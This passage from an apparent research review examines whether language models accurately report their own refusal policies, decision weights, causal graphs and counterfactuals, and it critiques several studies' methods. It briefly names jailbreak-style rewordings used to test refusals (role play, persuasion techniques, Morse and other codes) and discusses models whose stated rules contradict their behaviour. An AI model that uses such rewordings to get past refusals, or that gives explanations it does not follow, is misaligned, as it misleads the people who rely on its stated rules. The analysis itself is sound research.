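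GPT-4.1's own score is also a problem, because it is more than twice as high as a simple refusal rate would be. The model refused 67% of the original prompts and 23% of the reworded ones, and the benchmark has twenty rewordings of each prompt. If every version counted equally, GPT-4.1 would have refused about 25% of them, which would give a score of about 0.25.

In the audit's examples, GPT-4.1's score covers about 200 responses for categories with an Absolute rule, such as threats, but appears to cover only the ten original prompts for copyright and religious proselytizing, where its rules were Adaptive. GPT-4.1 refused all ten copyright prompts and scored 1.00, while o4-mini scored 0.59 on a larger set that included rewordings. DeepSeek and Llama scored 0.07 and 0.08 on copyright, which would be impossible with only ten prompts. The paper attributes GPT-4.1's perfect score to its more nuanced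 description of its policy, but the model may simply have had an easier test. Since most of its rules were Adaptive, this could account for much of its lead over DeepSeek and Llama.

The response counts also differ between models that stated the same type of rule. All four models claimed absolute refusal in a category about harming animals. Based on their scores and violation counts, about 200 responses went into the score for each of GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Llama, but about 140 for DeepSeek. The four scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. Since all four rules made the same prediction, this range mostly reflects how often each model refused.

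Some of the evidence holds up despite these problems. If a model states that it refuses to write any threat, whatever the wording, and then writes one, its behavior contradicts its stated rule. Showing this requires only a request that clearly belongs to the category and a response that clearly complies, without any comparison between rule types.

### Rewordings and miscounted refusals

The benchmark has 9,450 prompts per model, including rewordings. If the audit gave all of them to all four models, they account for 37,800 of its 47,496 responses, and the rewordings alone account for about three-quarters of all responses. The scores therefore depend heavily on how the models handle rewordings. They also depend heavily on whether the audit correctly identifies refusals.

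The twenty kinds of rewording include slang, misspellings, role play, five persuasion techniques, four codes such as Morse, and translations into five languages. They are a fair test of an Absolute rule, since a model whose stated rule is to refuse whatever the phrasing should also refuse a misspelt request. They are a less fair test of a Conditional rule, because a persuasive version may supply a reason that the model had listed as an exception. Compliance would then fit the rule, but the expected response in the audit is still a refusal.

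The audit classifies most replies by their wording. A short reply with a phrase such as "can't help" counts as a refusal, and a reply with substantial text and no such phrase counts as compliance. A language model judges only the replies that mix the two. If the list of phrases is in English, a long refusal in Tamil would count as compliance.

Xie and colleagues compared ways of scoring refusals with human judgments and found that keyword matching alone did poorly. Its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 37%, compared with 81% for a small model trained on human labels. The audit's method should do better than pure keyword matching because it sends mixed replies to a judge. In the audit, treating partial compliance more strictly or more leniently moved the scores by at most 0.008, but this check does not cover replies that the keywords misclassified outright.

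Many models respond with gibberish to requests written in code because they cannot read them. Xie and colleagues count a reply as compliance only if its content helps with the request, so they count gibberish as a refusal. The audit's method could count a long stretch of gibberish as compliance if it contains no apology.

This may explain part of the fall in refusals. In Xie and colleagues' results, refusals fell by about 17 points for GPT-4o and 9 for Llama-3-70B, averaged over the twenty rewordings. The audit found much larger falls in later models from the same families, 44 points for GPT-4.1 and 37 for Llama-3.3-70B. If every coded request to Llama-3-70B were counted as compliance, its average fall would be about 29 points instead of 9. The models differ, so this comparison can't establish that the audit miscounted, but it is a reason to trust the results on the original prompts more.

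Another scoring choice helps o4-mini. The audit reached that model through Microsoft's Azure service, whose filter blocks some requests before the model can respond. The audit counts each block as a refusal by the model, but the filter is separate software, so a block is no evidence that o4-mini would have followed its rule. Without a count of blocked requests, nobody can tell how much of the 0.800 reflects the model's own behavior.

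The paper calls DeepSeek-V3.1 an external judge, but it is one of the four models under test. DeepSeek sorted its own policies and judged ambiguous responses, including its own. GPT-4o closely agreed with how DeepSeek's policies were sorted, so favouritism in the sorting is unlikely, but that check did not cover how DeepSeek judged responses.

### What the models thought they were describing

The audit's rules may also be poor descriptions because of how the audit elicited them. The models saw only a category name, and the audit often gave its categories harsher names than the benchmark had. The benchmark's "Legal Consulting Advice" became "Unauthorized legal advice", and financial advice became "Risky financial advice". A model's stated rule against unauthorised legal advice may not be meant to cover ordinary legal help. One test prompt in that category asks for a lease for a house in New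 Jersey. GPT-4.1 was willing to draft it, which the audit counted as a violation.

Other category names describe something different from their prompts. The audit calls the benchmark's "Animal-Related Crimes" category "Dangerous advice: animal poisoning", but some of its prompts concern hunting and fishing. One prompt under "Crime instructions (burglary)" asks how to persuade a neighbour that part of his yard belongs to the user. Answering it may be unwise, but it does not break a rule against burglary instructions. The five lowest-scoring categories were inspected by hand for the audit, and their names were judged to fit the prompts. The mismatches in the other categories still matter, because a stated rule can only be tested on requests it covers.

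Xie and colleagues did not intend every model to refuse all of the categories. They advise users of their benchmark to leave out any topics those users consider permissible, such as legal advice. The *Dataset Card for SORRY-Bench Dataset (2025/03)* (2025) records that a later version dropped impersonation, partly because most models more or less comply with such requests. The audit kept all 45 categories, which is defensible because a model can state an inaccurate rule about a harmless topic as well as a dangerous one. With all of them included, a low score is not necessarily a safety failure.

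The paper acknowledges that its five questions may push models toward firmer commitments than they would otherwise make. The questions demand precise criteria, discourage answers such as "context matters", and present each category as a matter of safety policy. This wording might lead a model to claim that it refuses every request in a category, because that answer sounds responsible. The pilot also included a version that first asked for one request the model would answer, one it would never answer, and the difference between them. This version seems better for finding where a model draws the line, because the model has to give an acceptable request before it states a rule.

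The main results use one stated policy per model and category, so they cannot show whether the policies change with the wording of the question. The audit also lacks a generic control (the same questions about AI systems in general), so GPT-4.1's better-fitting rules may reflect only a good general idea of what AI assistants refuse.

### Forecasts for single requests

No one seems to have repeated the audit on newer models. The closest test, *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026), covers Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.1 405B. Each model predicted whether it would refuse a given request, rather than stating a rule for a whole category, and then received the same request in a fresh conversation. The 300 requests covered five levels of harm, from clearly safe to clearly harmful, and each came with two paraphrases.

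| Model | Correct forecasts | Correct on requests it almost always answered | Correct on requests it usually answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 77.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 93.8% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 96.4% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 68.7% | 55.6% |

These figures are much higher than most of the audit's scores. The models are different and mostly newer, and the task is easier because a model that is given the request doesn't have to infer what a category name covers. Gondil also used ordinary paraphrases, not codes or persuasion techniques. Poor self-knowledge is therefore only one possible reason for the low scores in the audit.

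Two of the models overestimated how often they would refuse, as the models in the audit did. Sonnet 4 wrongly forecast refusal 60 times and compliance only three times. Llama 3.1 405B also expected to refuse far more than it did, even though its forecasts separated the requests it refused from those it complied with about as well as Sonnet 4.5's did. GPT-5.2's errors were nearly balanced, with 45 false forecasts of refusal and 55 of compliance, while Sonnet 4.5 leaned slightly toward forecasting compliance.

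The results depend on what counts as a refusal. Gondil counted a response as a refusal even if the model declined only part of the request and helped with the rest. When only full refusals counted, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 56.8%, below Llama's 79.7%. The forecast "I will refuse" is ambiguous if a model often refuses only part of a request.

High accuracy also doesn't require much self-knowledge here. Gondil reports that models refused 0.3% of the requests at the middle level of harm and 57% at the next level up. If they answered everything at the two lowest levels and refused everything at the highest, someone who knew only the harm level could forecast refusal for the top two levels and be right about 93% of the time, as often as Sonnet 4 and more often than GPT-5.2 or Llama. Gondil's experiment had no generic control either.

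## Reported weights, main reasons and causal graphs

Lenders usually consider more than one factor. When asked how it assesses applications, the loan model might report that income counts twice as much as years in a job, that credit history matters most, or that postcode plays no part. A researcher testing such a rule has to work out how much each factor influenced the decisions, which a list of approvals and refusals doesn't directly show.

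As with a threshold, a model could correctly report a heavy weight on income just by describing lenders in general. One way to avoid this is to give the model weights that nobody would guess and then ask it to report them.

### Planting weights in a model

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. Each of their 100 characters made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats, and Thor between refrigerators. A character's two options always differed on the same five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 50 examples of each character's choices, which showed the two options and the preferred one but never the weights.

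Each character prefers the option with the higher weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here w is the weight of an attribute and x is the option's value on it, scaled from 0 (lowest possible) to 1 (highest possible). One of Macbeth's choices might look like this, with three attributes and invented numbers.

| Attribute | Weight | Flat A's value | Flat B's value | Flat A's points | Flat B's points |
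|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −40 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −36 | −12 |
| Ceiling height | +70 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +35 | +28 |
| Natural light | +20 | 0.8 | 0.6 | +16 | +12 |
| Total | | | | 15 | 28 |

Macbeth chooses flat B, although flat A is larger, taller and brighter. General knowledge about buyers would suggest flat A and a positive weight on floor area. If a model reports a weight of about −40 instead, it must have learned that from the example choices.

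Fine-tuning may not plant the weights perfectly, so Plunkett and colleagues also measured the weights the models actually used. They gave each model 50 new choices per character, each in a fresh conversation. They then estimated the weights by logistic regression, as for a switching point but with five attributes instead of one. These learned weights correlated with the planted ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

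The models then received ten more decisions per character, again in separate conversations, and had to report how heavily they weighted each attribute without giving the decision itself. Their reported weights correlated with their learned weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the original models, which lacked the planted preferences, correlated with the same learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so general knowledge explains almost none of the accuracy.

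With a correlation of 0.54, the model's reports are still far from reliable. If the weights roughly follow a bell curve centred on zero, the model reports the right direction for about 68% of attributes, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure also pools 500 weights from 100 characters, so the reports might be accurate for some characters and very inaccurate for others. Correlation also ignores scale, so a model that reported every weight at half its true size would still have a correlation of 1.

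The weights belong to a character the model is playing, so they are an unusual kind of stated rule. Comparing the reports with the choices is still fair because both concern the same character, unlike in Gu and colleagues' dating question.

### Training models to report better

Plunkett and colleagues then trained each model on one correct report for each of 50 characters and tested it on the other 50. They repeated this with the halves swapped. The correlation rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The models can't simply have memorised the answers, because they had seen no reports for the test characters, whose random weights were different.

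The improvement carried over to preferences that the researchers had not planted. They introduced 100 new characters facing new kinds of decision, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, and the models had to judge for themselves what each character would want. Training on reports raised the correlation between reported and fitted weights from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

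Some of this gain may come from learning how to use the rating scale rather than from better self-knowledge. The prompt has the model rate "how heavily" it weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100. A model that avoids high prices has a negative fitted weight on price, but it might answer +80 if it uses the number only to show how much price mattered. The training examples included many negative weights and could have taught the models to use the sign for direction. Their scores on new characters would then rise even if their self-knowledge had not improved.

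General knowledge could again explain the match between choices and reports, because a model can guess what Jean Valjean would want and use that guess for both. The original models' reports ruled this out for planted weights, but the experiment on ordinary weights had no such control. It also tested only choices between two options with five numerical attributes, so it can't show whether the training would improve a model's account of, say, its refusals.

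Plunkett and colleagues note that the trained models' reports are close in accuracy to those of the people choosing homes in Morris and colleagues' work. The comparison is loose, because the human studies averaged correlations calculated separately for each person, and those people had not been trained to report their weights.

### Are planted weights easier to report?

Before training on reports, both models described planted weights slightly better than ordinary ones (0.54 against 0.46 for GPT-4o, and 0.50 against 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini). This is surprising, since general knowledge should help only with the ordinary weights. But the gap is small, the paper does not test it, and it nearly disappears after training.

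The gap may come from the measurement. The planted weights were spread evenly over a wide range, and a wide spread tends to raise a correlation. The planted rule was also a weighted sum, which is the form the regression assumes. When a model follows its own preferences, it may take shortcuts that the regression describes poorly, as most participants did in Morris and colleagues' study of homes and films.

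*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that fine-tuning could have changed what the model knows about its preferences as well as its choices. An accurate report would then be a remembered fact and involve no monitoring of the decision. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their models were introspecting. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), however, cites an experiment in which researchers used only a steering vector (a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity) to make a model seek risk, and the model could still describe the tendency. The paper takes this as a sign that such reports come at least partly from an introspective mechanism.

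The two explanations predict different behaviour when a model changes. If later training makes the loan model more cautious, a remembered fact about its old weights could go out of date without anyone noticing, while a report that draws on the decision process would change with the decisions.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for this connection inside the network. They repeated the planting with Qwen3 open models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose well, with learned and planted weights correlating at about 0.9, but their reports were much worse. Before the planting, every model except the smallest had described its ordinary preferences better than chance. Afterwards, the 4-billion and 8-billion models' reports correlated negatively with their choices, and only the 32-billion model's reports began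 to recover. Planted weights are therefore not always easier to report.

The 32-billion-parameter model also learned to choose by a steady rule long before it could state that rule. In an early saved version, the planted and learned weights already correlated at 0.82, but the reported and learned weights correlated at only about 0.25. In a later version, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never seen an example of a report.

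Atkinson and colleagues propose an explanation based on where the model stores the preferences. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, 64 in this case, and fine-tuning can store a preference at any depth. When the researchers removed the fine-tuned changes layer by layer, the later version's choices and reports responded five or six layers earlier than the early version's. This suggests that the preferences had moved towards the start of the network, where more of its existing mechanisms for putting information into words could use them.

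They tested this idea on a 14-billion-parameter model that had failed to report accurately after all 40 of its layers were fine-tuned. Fine-tuning only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports markedly more accurate.

Next, they added one new character to both versions of the 32-billion-parameter model, repeating this for each of 32 characters. They then estimated how much each part of the added training contributed to choosing and to reporting. In the models that reported accurately, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the others, reporting still relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49. Overlap between the two tasks, measured on a scale where 1 means they rely on the same parts in the same proportions, averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

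This is good evidence that an accurate report can share a source with the decision. However, every accurate model was built on the later version and every inaccurate one on the early version, so part of the difference in overlap could come from the amount of earlier training. The experiment also covers only planted preferences, and a model's ordinary lending preferences may be located elsewhere in the model.

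### The reason a model names

People who ask a model for its reasons usually want the main one, not a full set of weights. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) asked models to choose between two options and name the most important attribute for the choice, in a one-line answer such as "A. Safety." The options were drugs, public policies or pieces of software. Each option had four attributes rated low, medium or high, and was better than the other option on at least one attribute.

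The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. For every model, setting and theme, they fitted a logistic regression to 4,800 choices on 400 problems to estimate each attribute's weight. They then applied each regression to 100 new problems. An attribute's contribution is its weight multiplied by the number of levels by which one option beats the other on that attribute. The driver is the attribute that contributes most to the option the regression predicts.

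Suppose the fitted weights are 1.2 for a drug's efficacy, 0.9 for safety, 0.5 for durability and 0.4 for adherence. Drug A is one level better on efficacy and on durability, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they tie on adherence. Efficacy and durability contribute 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7 towards A, and safety contributes 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 towards B. The regression narrowly predicts B, and safety is the driver even though efficacy has the larger weight.

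In a separate conversation, the same model scored how decisive each attribute difference was for the stated goal, without making a choice. The highest-scoring attribute (ignoring ties between the options) is a second candidate for the driver.

| Theme | Regression predicts the choice | Named attribute matches the driver | Highest-scored attribute matches the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 77.9% | 57.4% | 63.3% |
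| Policy | 83.2% | 69.7% | 66.7% |
| Software | 80.0% | 55.9% | 54.1% |
| All | 80.4% | 61.0% | 61.3% |

A model that named one of its chosen option's advantages at random would match in a little over half of all cases, by a rough estimate that allows for how often the models chose the option with more advantages. This is a fairer baseline for the observed 61.0% than the 25% expected from naming any of the four attributes at random. A model that understands the task will name an attribute on which its chosen option is better, and there are at most three of those. If all levels are equally common, each option is better on exactly one attribute in 24% of problems, so there the choice alone determines the answer.

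The scoring also has a ceiling well below 100%. In the drug example, the regression gives A a 47.5% chance of being chosen. When the model chooses A and sensibly names efficacy, the answer counts as a mismatch because the driver supports B. The regression mispredicts 19.6% of choices overall. If models always named an advantage of the option they chose, they could not match in any of those cases, and the overall 61.0% would mean they matched in about 76% of the rest.

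The separate scoring is close to a generic control because it concerns the decision problem rather than the model's own choice. It identified the driver just as often as the model's named reason did. The models' explanations of their choices therefore seem to contain little beyond a general judgment of which differences matter.

Results varied widely between models. GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning matched in 36.8% of software cases, while GPT-5-mini with extended reasoning matched in 85.2% of policy cases. Extended reasoning raised the match rate for GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-14B in every theme. It lowered the rate for Ministral-3-14B, but the researchers had to use a differently trained version of that model for extended reasoning, and that version's choices were also harder to predict.

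Models did not name attributes arbitrarily. When Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with an irrelevant attribute, either the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of its label border, the models named that attribute in at most 0.3% of cases.

### When the fitted weights are a poor standard

A mismatch counts against the model's report only if the regression has found the real driver. When two attributes contribute almost equally, small errors in the fitted weights can change which one ranks first. Freedman and Toni sorted the cases by the gap between the top two contributions, this time defining the driver by the option the model chose. The named attribute differed from the driver 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter with the largest. Many mismatches therefore come from near ties, where asking for a single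 main reason forces an arbitrary answer. Near ties are a less likely explanation for the mismatches in the quarter with the largest gaps.

The researchers also tried two regressions that were more flexible than the original. They gave the same driver as the original in about 93% and 96% of cases on the main themes, and the overall match hardly changed. The form of the regression therefore matters much less than near ties do.

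A more direct check is to remove an attribute and see whether the choice changes. In three of the model and theme combinations, Freedman and Toni found 314 cases in which the attribute the model named was not the driver identified by the regression. Removing the driver changed the choice in 59.2% of these cases, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36.0%, so the regression was usually the better guide to what mattered. Some of these changes may be noise, because the study also compared pairs of answers to the same problem, sometimes with the order or labels changed, and about 27% of the pairs differed. This makes it hard to tell how much influence the named attributes had.

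Correlated attributes are a bigger problem outside the laboratory. In real loan files, income and credit score tend to rise together, so a model that relies only on income will make nearly the same decisions as one that weights both equally, and a regression can't reliably distinguish the two. When two factors correlate at 0.9, the standard error of each fitted weight is about 2.3 times as large as when they are uncorrelated, and a researcher needs about five times as many cases for the same precision. If the loan model reports that it uses only income and the regression splits the weight evenly, the report may still be right. Freedman and Toni largely avoided this problem by combining attribute levels at random. A bank can do the same with invented applications but not with its own records.

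The researcher must also measure the attributes properly. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what people say they value in AI responses with what they reward. It measured creativity by the variety of words in a response, but that variety had almost no relation to how creative the response seemed to people. Someone who rewards creativity would then seem to ignore it. Similarly, a loan model that reports a heavy weight on "financial stability" could seem to ignore it if the researcher measures stability by years at one address.

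Finally, a model may not have a single set of decision weights. Ford and colleagues concluded that no single utility function, a formula that gives each option a value, could accurately reproduce their models' price estimates. If a model's preferences shift with the question in this way, the fitted weights and the reported weights are both averages over changing preferences, and they can differ without either being false.

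### Causal graphs as commitments

Models can also report that some factors have no influence at all. One way is to draw a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from income to default means that income directly affects the risk of default. Leaving out an arrow is also a claim, and a stricter one than naming a main reason. Packaging symmetry could slightly affect many choices without being the main reason for any of them, but it should have no effect on the choices of a model that has reported it as irrelevant.

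*Do LLMs Follow Their Self-Reported Causal Graphs?*, a 2026 workshop paper, tests these commitments on admissions and loan default. A model first reports a graph for the task, then predicts individual cases in new conversations that don't include the graph. The audit changes factors that the graph implies are irrelevant and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It also checks whether the model uses information from after the outcome, such as a debt collector's letter in a loan case, which exists only because the borrower has already stopped paying.

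The graphs often implied clear, testable claims, and the models' predictions frequently violated them. The models' predictive accuracy, instability in the graphs and random variation in the answers could each account for some of the violations, but none fully explained them. The size of a violation also matters. A change in predicted risk from 20% to 21% and a change from 20% to 60% both violate a claim that a factor is irrelevant, but only the second would worry a bank.

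A fair test has to take the whole graph into account. Suppose the loan model draws an arrow from postcode to income and another from income to default, but none directly from postcode to default. If the application states the applicant's income, changing the postcode should not change the prediction. If the application omits income, the postcode is legitimate evidence of it, so a prediction that changes with the postcode still fits the graph.

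A model that draws such a graph also may not be describing its own decisions. A graph of loan default is most naturally a description of the world, and a factor that doesn't cause default, such as the debt collector's letter, can still be an excellent predictor of it. A model asked only for an accurate forecast could reasonably use the letter while drawing a graph in which the letter has no influence on default.

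*Before Normative and Moral Alignment*, a related position paper, answers this by treating the graph as a public contract. On this view, once the model has offered the graph as a rationale, people may hold its later decisions to it, given the variables in the task and the time of the decision. The graph need not accurately describe the world or the model's hidden computation. A bank could reasonably demand this, but the model should be told that it is making a commitment. Otherwise, a violation may only reflect a different interpretation of the request.

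A model can follow the causal graph it reports even if that graph is unfair, such as one with an arrow from ethnicity to creditworthiness. Critics can then object to a rule the model actually uses. If the model instead reports an unobjectionable graph and ignores it, which the position paper calls "an ornament", critics have nothing useful to object to.

A researcher can also infer a causal graph from a model's behaviour instead of asking the model for one. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) builds a graph of the concepts that lead a model to its prediction, then checks how stable the graph is and how well it predicts the model's outputs. Comparing that graph with the one the model reports would show which arrows differ, not just that some commitment failed. The inferred graph would need the same scrutiny as fitted weights.

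Reminding the models of the graph did not remove the violations, so forgetting it can't be the whole explanation. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when eight models wrote rubrics or checklists before deciding. The models' decisions seemed consistent with what they had written, but when the researchers edited a checklist to require a different decision, the models often failed to follow the edit, even though the checklist was still in view. The original agreement may therefore have come from the model reaching the same conclusion separately in the checklist and the decision.

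## Naming the change that would reverse a decision

A model can also explain a decision by naming a change that would have reversed it. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a 62-year-old patient and adds, "I would have decided otherwise if the patient had been under 50." This kind of statement is called a counterfactual, and it is easy to check. A researcher changes only the patient's age, to 49, and gives the new case to the model in a fresh conversation. If the model still predicts heart disease, the statement was false.

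The statement also makes a claim about the model's decision boundary, which separates the cases that get one answer from the cases that get the other. If the patient's other details stay fixed, the boundary is a single age, the model's switching point for that patient. "Under 50" puts that age at 50, so the model should change its answer at 49 and keep it at 50. "I would have decided otherwise had the patient been 30" is a weaker claim because it only puts the boundary somewhere between 30 and 62, so a doctor can learn very little from it even if it is true. Each statement covers only one point on the boundary, since the model might switch at a different age for a patient with higher cholesterol.

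*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests claims about what alters a model's behaviour. Because a model's answers can vary between runs, it compares rates of the behaviour instead of single answers. A claim that an edit matters counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. Claims about edits with effects in between count as neither.

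### Edits that go too far or not far enough

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) asked seven models for counterfactuals to their own predictions. The models, all from 2024 or 2025, included GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 (from age and education), whether a house cost more than $1.5 million (from its area and how many bedrooms, bathrooms and floors it had), and whether a patient had heart disease (from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol).

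Each attribute had a short list of possible values, and the researchers collected each model's prediction for all the combinations, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task. They knew each model's whole decision boundary, so they could look up its answer to any changed case.

After each prediction, the model had to edit the data so that it would have given the opposite answer. One version of the request allowed an edit of any size. The other asked for the smallest edit that would work and explained how the researchers would measure size.

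The first measure, validity, is the share of edits that reverse the model's answer. The second, excess distance, is how much further an edit goes than it needed to:

excess distance = d(original, model's edit) − d(original, nearest case with the opposite answer)

The researchers calculated the distance d by dividing the change in each attribute by that attribute's full range and averaging the results. A distance of 0 means nothing changed, and 1 means every attribute moved from one extreme to the other.

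Suppose a model values a house with 4,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors at less than $1.5 million. If nothing else changed, it would switch its answer once the area reached 6,000 square feet. When asked for an edit that would reverse its answer, the model could propose changing any of these features.

| Edit | Area (sq ft) | Bedrooms | Bathrooms | Floors | Distance | Reverses the answer? |
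|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest house allowed | 10,000 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 0.62 | Yes |
| Smallest edit that works | 6,000 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.05 | Yes |
| One step up in area | 4,500 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.01 | No |

Area ranges from 500 to 10,000 square feet, so an extra 2,000 is 21% of the range, and averaging over four attributes gives a distance of 0.05. The largest house, with an excess distance of about 0.56, is a true counterfactual but hardly narrows down where the boundary lies. The one-step edit is false because it implies that the model switches between 4,000 and 4,500 square feet, when it switches between 5,500 and 6,000.

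The models made both kinds of error. These are averages over all seven.

| Task | Validity, no limit on size | Excess distance, no limit on size | Validity, smallest edit | Excess distance, smallest edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 0.13 | 36% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 96% | 0.36 | 20% | 0.03 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 0.36 | 27% | 0.02 |

With no limit on the size of the edit, the models nearly always reversed their answers, but they changed much more than they needed to. When o3 had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house allowed 46% of the time. That takes very little self-knowledge, since anyone would guess that a model would give the largest house a high price. However, the request hadn't asked for a small change, so a large one was a legitimate answer.

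When asked for the smallest edit that would reverse their answer, the models usually gave one that didn't reverse it. The share of edits that worked ranged from 10% to 67%, with the highest from Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the income task. On average, the models found the exact smallest edit 15% of the time, compared with 3% when there was no limit on size.

Average validity over the three tasks was only 28%, which suggests bias as well as imprecision. A model with an imprecise but unbiased estimate of its boundary would overshoot about as often as it fell short, so roughly half of its edits would work. The lower figure suggests that the models tended to place the boundary too close to the original case. In lending, a refused applicant who is told that another $2,000 of income would have been enough might earn it, reapply and be refused again.

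The excess distances in the last column are small, but they cover only the edits that worked, as Mayne and colleagues acknowledge. A tiny edit works only if the case was already close to the boundary, and the failed edits could have missed by one step or by many. The small distances therefore do not mean that the models nearly found the boundary.

Models may not achieve near-perfect validity on other tasks, even with no limit on the size of the change. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), which used more open-ended tasks, found that models' predictions often disagreed with their own counterfactuals. A model can push every value in a four-attribute table to its extreme, but free text has no such easy solution.

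### Why the edits miss

If a model's decision boundary were unstable, nobody could describe it correctly. Mayne and colleagues tested for stability by having Llama 3.3 70B repeat its income predictions under 50 different wordings. The answers varied only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the edits that had originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings. At least in this model and task, the predictions followed a stable pattern that the model could not describe.

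A separate test checked whether the models could compare distances by asking which of four houses was closest to a given one. The three reasoning models were right at least 98% of the time and the other four 58% to 72% of the time, so poor arithmetic could explain some of the weaker models' errors. But o3 answered all 1,000 of these questions correctly, and its smallest edits still reversed its answer only 32% to 50% of the time.

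Mayne and colleagues then read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces on house prices and found none in which the model explicitly tried to predict its own answer. It treated the request as a question about the housing market, reasoning, for example, that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their choices.

Telling the model to predict its own answers barely helped. A new prompt gave it a six-step plan in which it had to propose at least five edits, predict its answer to each and adjust accordingly. Validity rose from 21.4% to 23.3%, but excess distance also rose, from 0.025 to 0.033. The model made explicit predictions, but they were often wrong. In one trace, it calculated that cutting a house from 10,000 to 9,500 square feet was the smallest possible change, then predicted that this would reverse its answer.

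This evidence comes from a few traces of one model, and a model's written reasoning may leave out part of what determines its answer. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models lack this skill because ordinary training never rewards them for predicting how they would answer in a separate conversation. If so, suitable training might help, though the 2025 paper did not test this. Training did help when Plunkett and colleagues taught models to report their decision weights.

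### Claims about a missing example

Models can also make claims about changes to the prompt itself. In *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models five solved problems followed by a new question, and asked whether they could still answer it correctly without the last solved problem. The researchers then removed that problem and asked the model the question. A claim matched the behaviour if the model said yes and answered correctly, or said no and answered wrongly. The questions were primary-school maths problems or trivia. Other versions of the test removed two of the solved problems, or the one most similar to the question.

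The models' claims matched their behaviour 52% of the time on average, about as often as a coin toss would. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did much better, at 77% to 84%.

These scores are a poor measure of self-knowledge, because some models gave the same reply almost every time. On the maths problems, Mistral-7B always answered yes, so its match rate of 38% is the share of problems it solved. Llama3-8B almost always answered no, so its 54% is the share it got wrong. If Llama3-8B had solved more of the problems and still answered no, its score would have fallen.

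GPT-4.1's results on the maths problems are also hard to believe. In one version, its claims matched its behaviour in 84% of cases, but it said yes and then answered correctly in only 50%. In the other 34% that matched, it must have said no and then failed, so it got at least a third of the problems wrong. Qwen2-7B, a far smaller model, solved 76% of the problems with all five examples present. The scoring or the published figures may contain a mistake.

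The test also reveals little about what would change a model's answers. Removing one solved problem changed accuracy by less than five points in each of the five models for which the paper gives both figures. The question was therefore close to "Can you solve this?", and a model could answer it from a general sense of difficulty without knowing what the missing example contributed.

### Whether explanations help an observer

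Harry Mayne, who led the work on decision boundaries, also led a study with a more favourable result, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026). It tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict the model's decisions in similar cases. The researchers reasoned that an explanation should help if it describes how the model really decides.

The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models made two-way decisions, such as whether a patient had diabetes, whether an employee would soon leave, or which group of people a self-driving car should spare. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five models then acted as observers. They saw a case and a model's answer to it, and predicted how that model would answer a changed version of the case. They made each prediction twice, once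 with the explanation and once without it.

The study used 7,000 pairs of original and changed cases. The researchers generated the self-driving car dilemmas. The other changed cases were existing records that differed from the original in one or two attributes. Using existing records avoids impossible combinations, such as a patient in her thirties who went through menopause after 40.

The comparison without an explanation matters because an observer may already know enough to guess the model's answer. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) raised this objection to tests in which people use explanations to predict a model's behavior.

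The measure is called normalized simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the shares of predictions that observers get right with and without the explanation. The numerator is the improvement in accuracy, and the denominator is the largest improvement possible. An NSG of 100% means the explanation made every prediction correct, 0 means it made no difference on balance, and a negative value means it made predictions worse. For GPT-5.2, observers were right 72.5% of the time without the explanation and 82.05% with it. The gain is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so the NSG is 34.7%.

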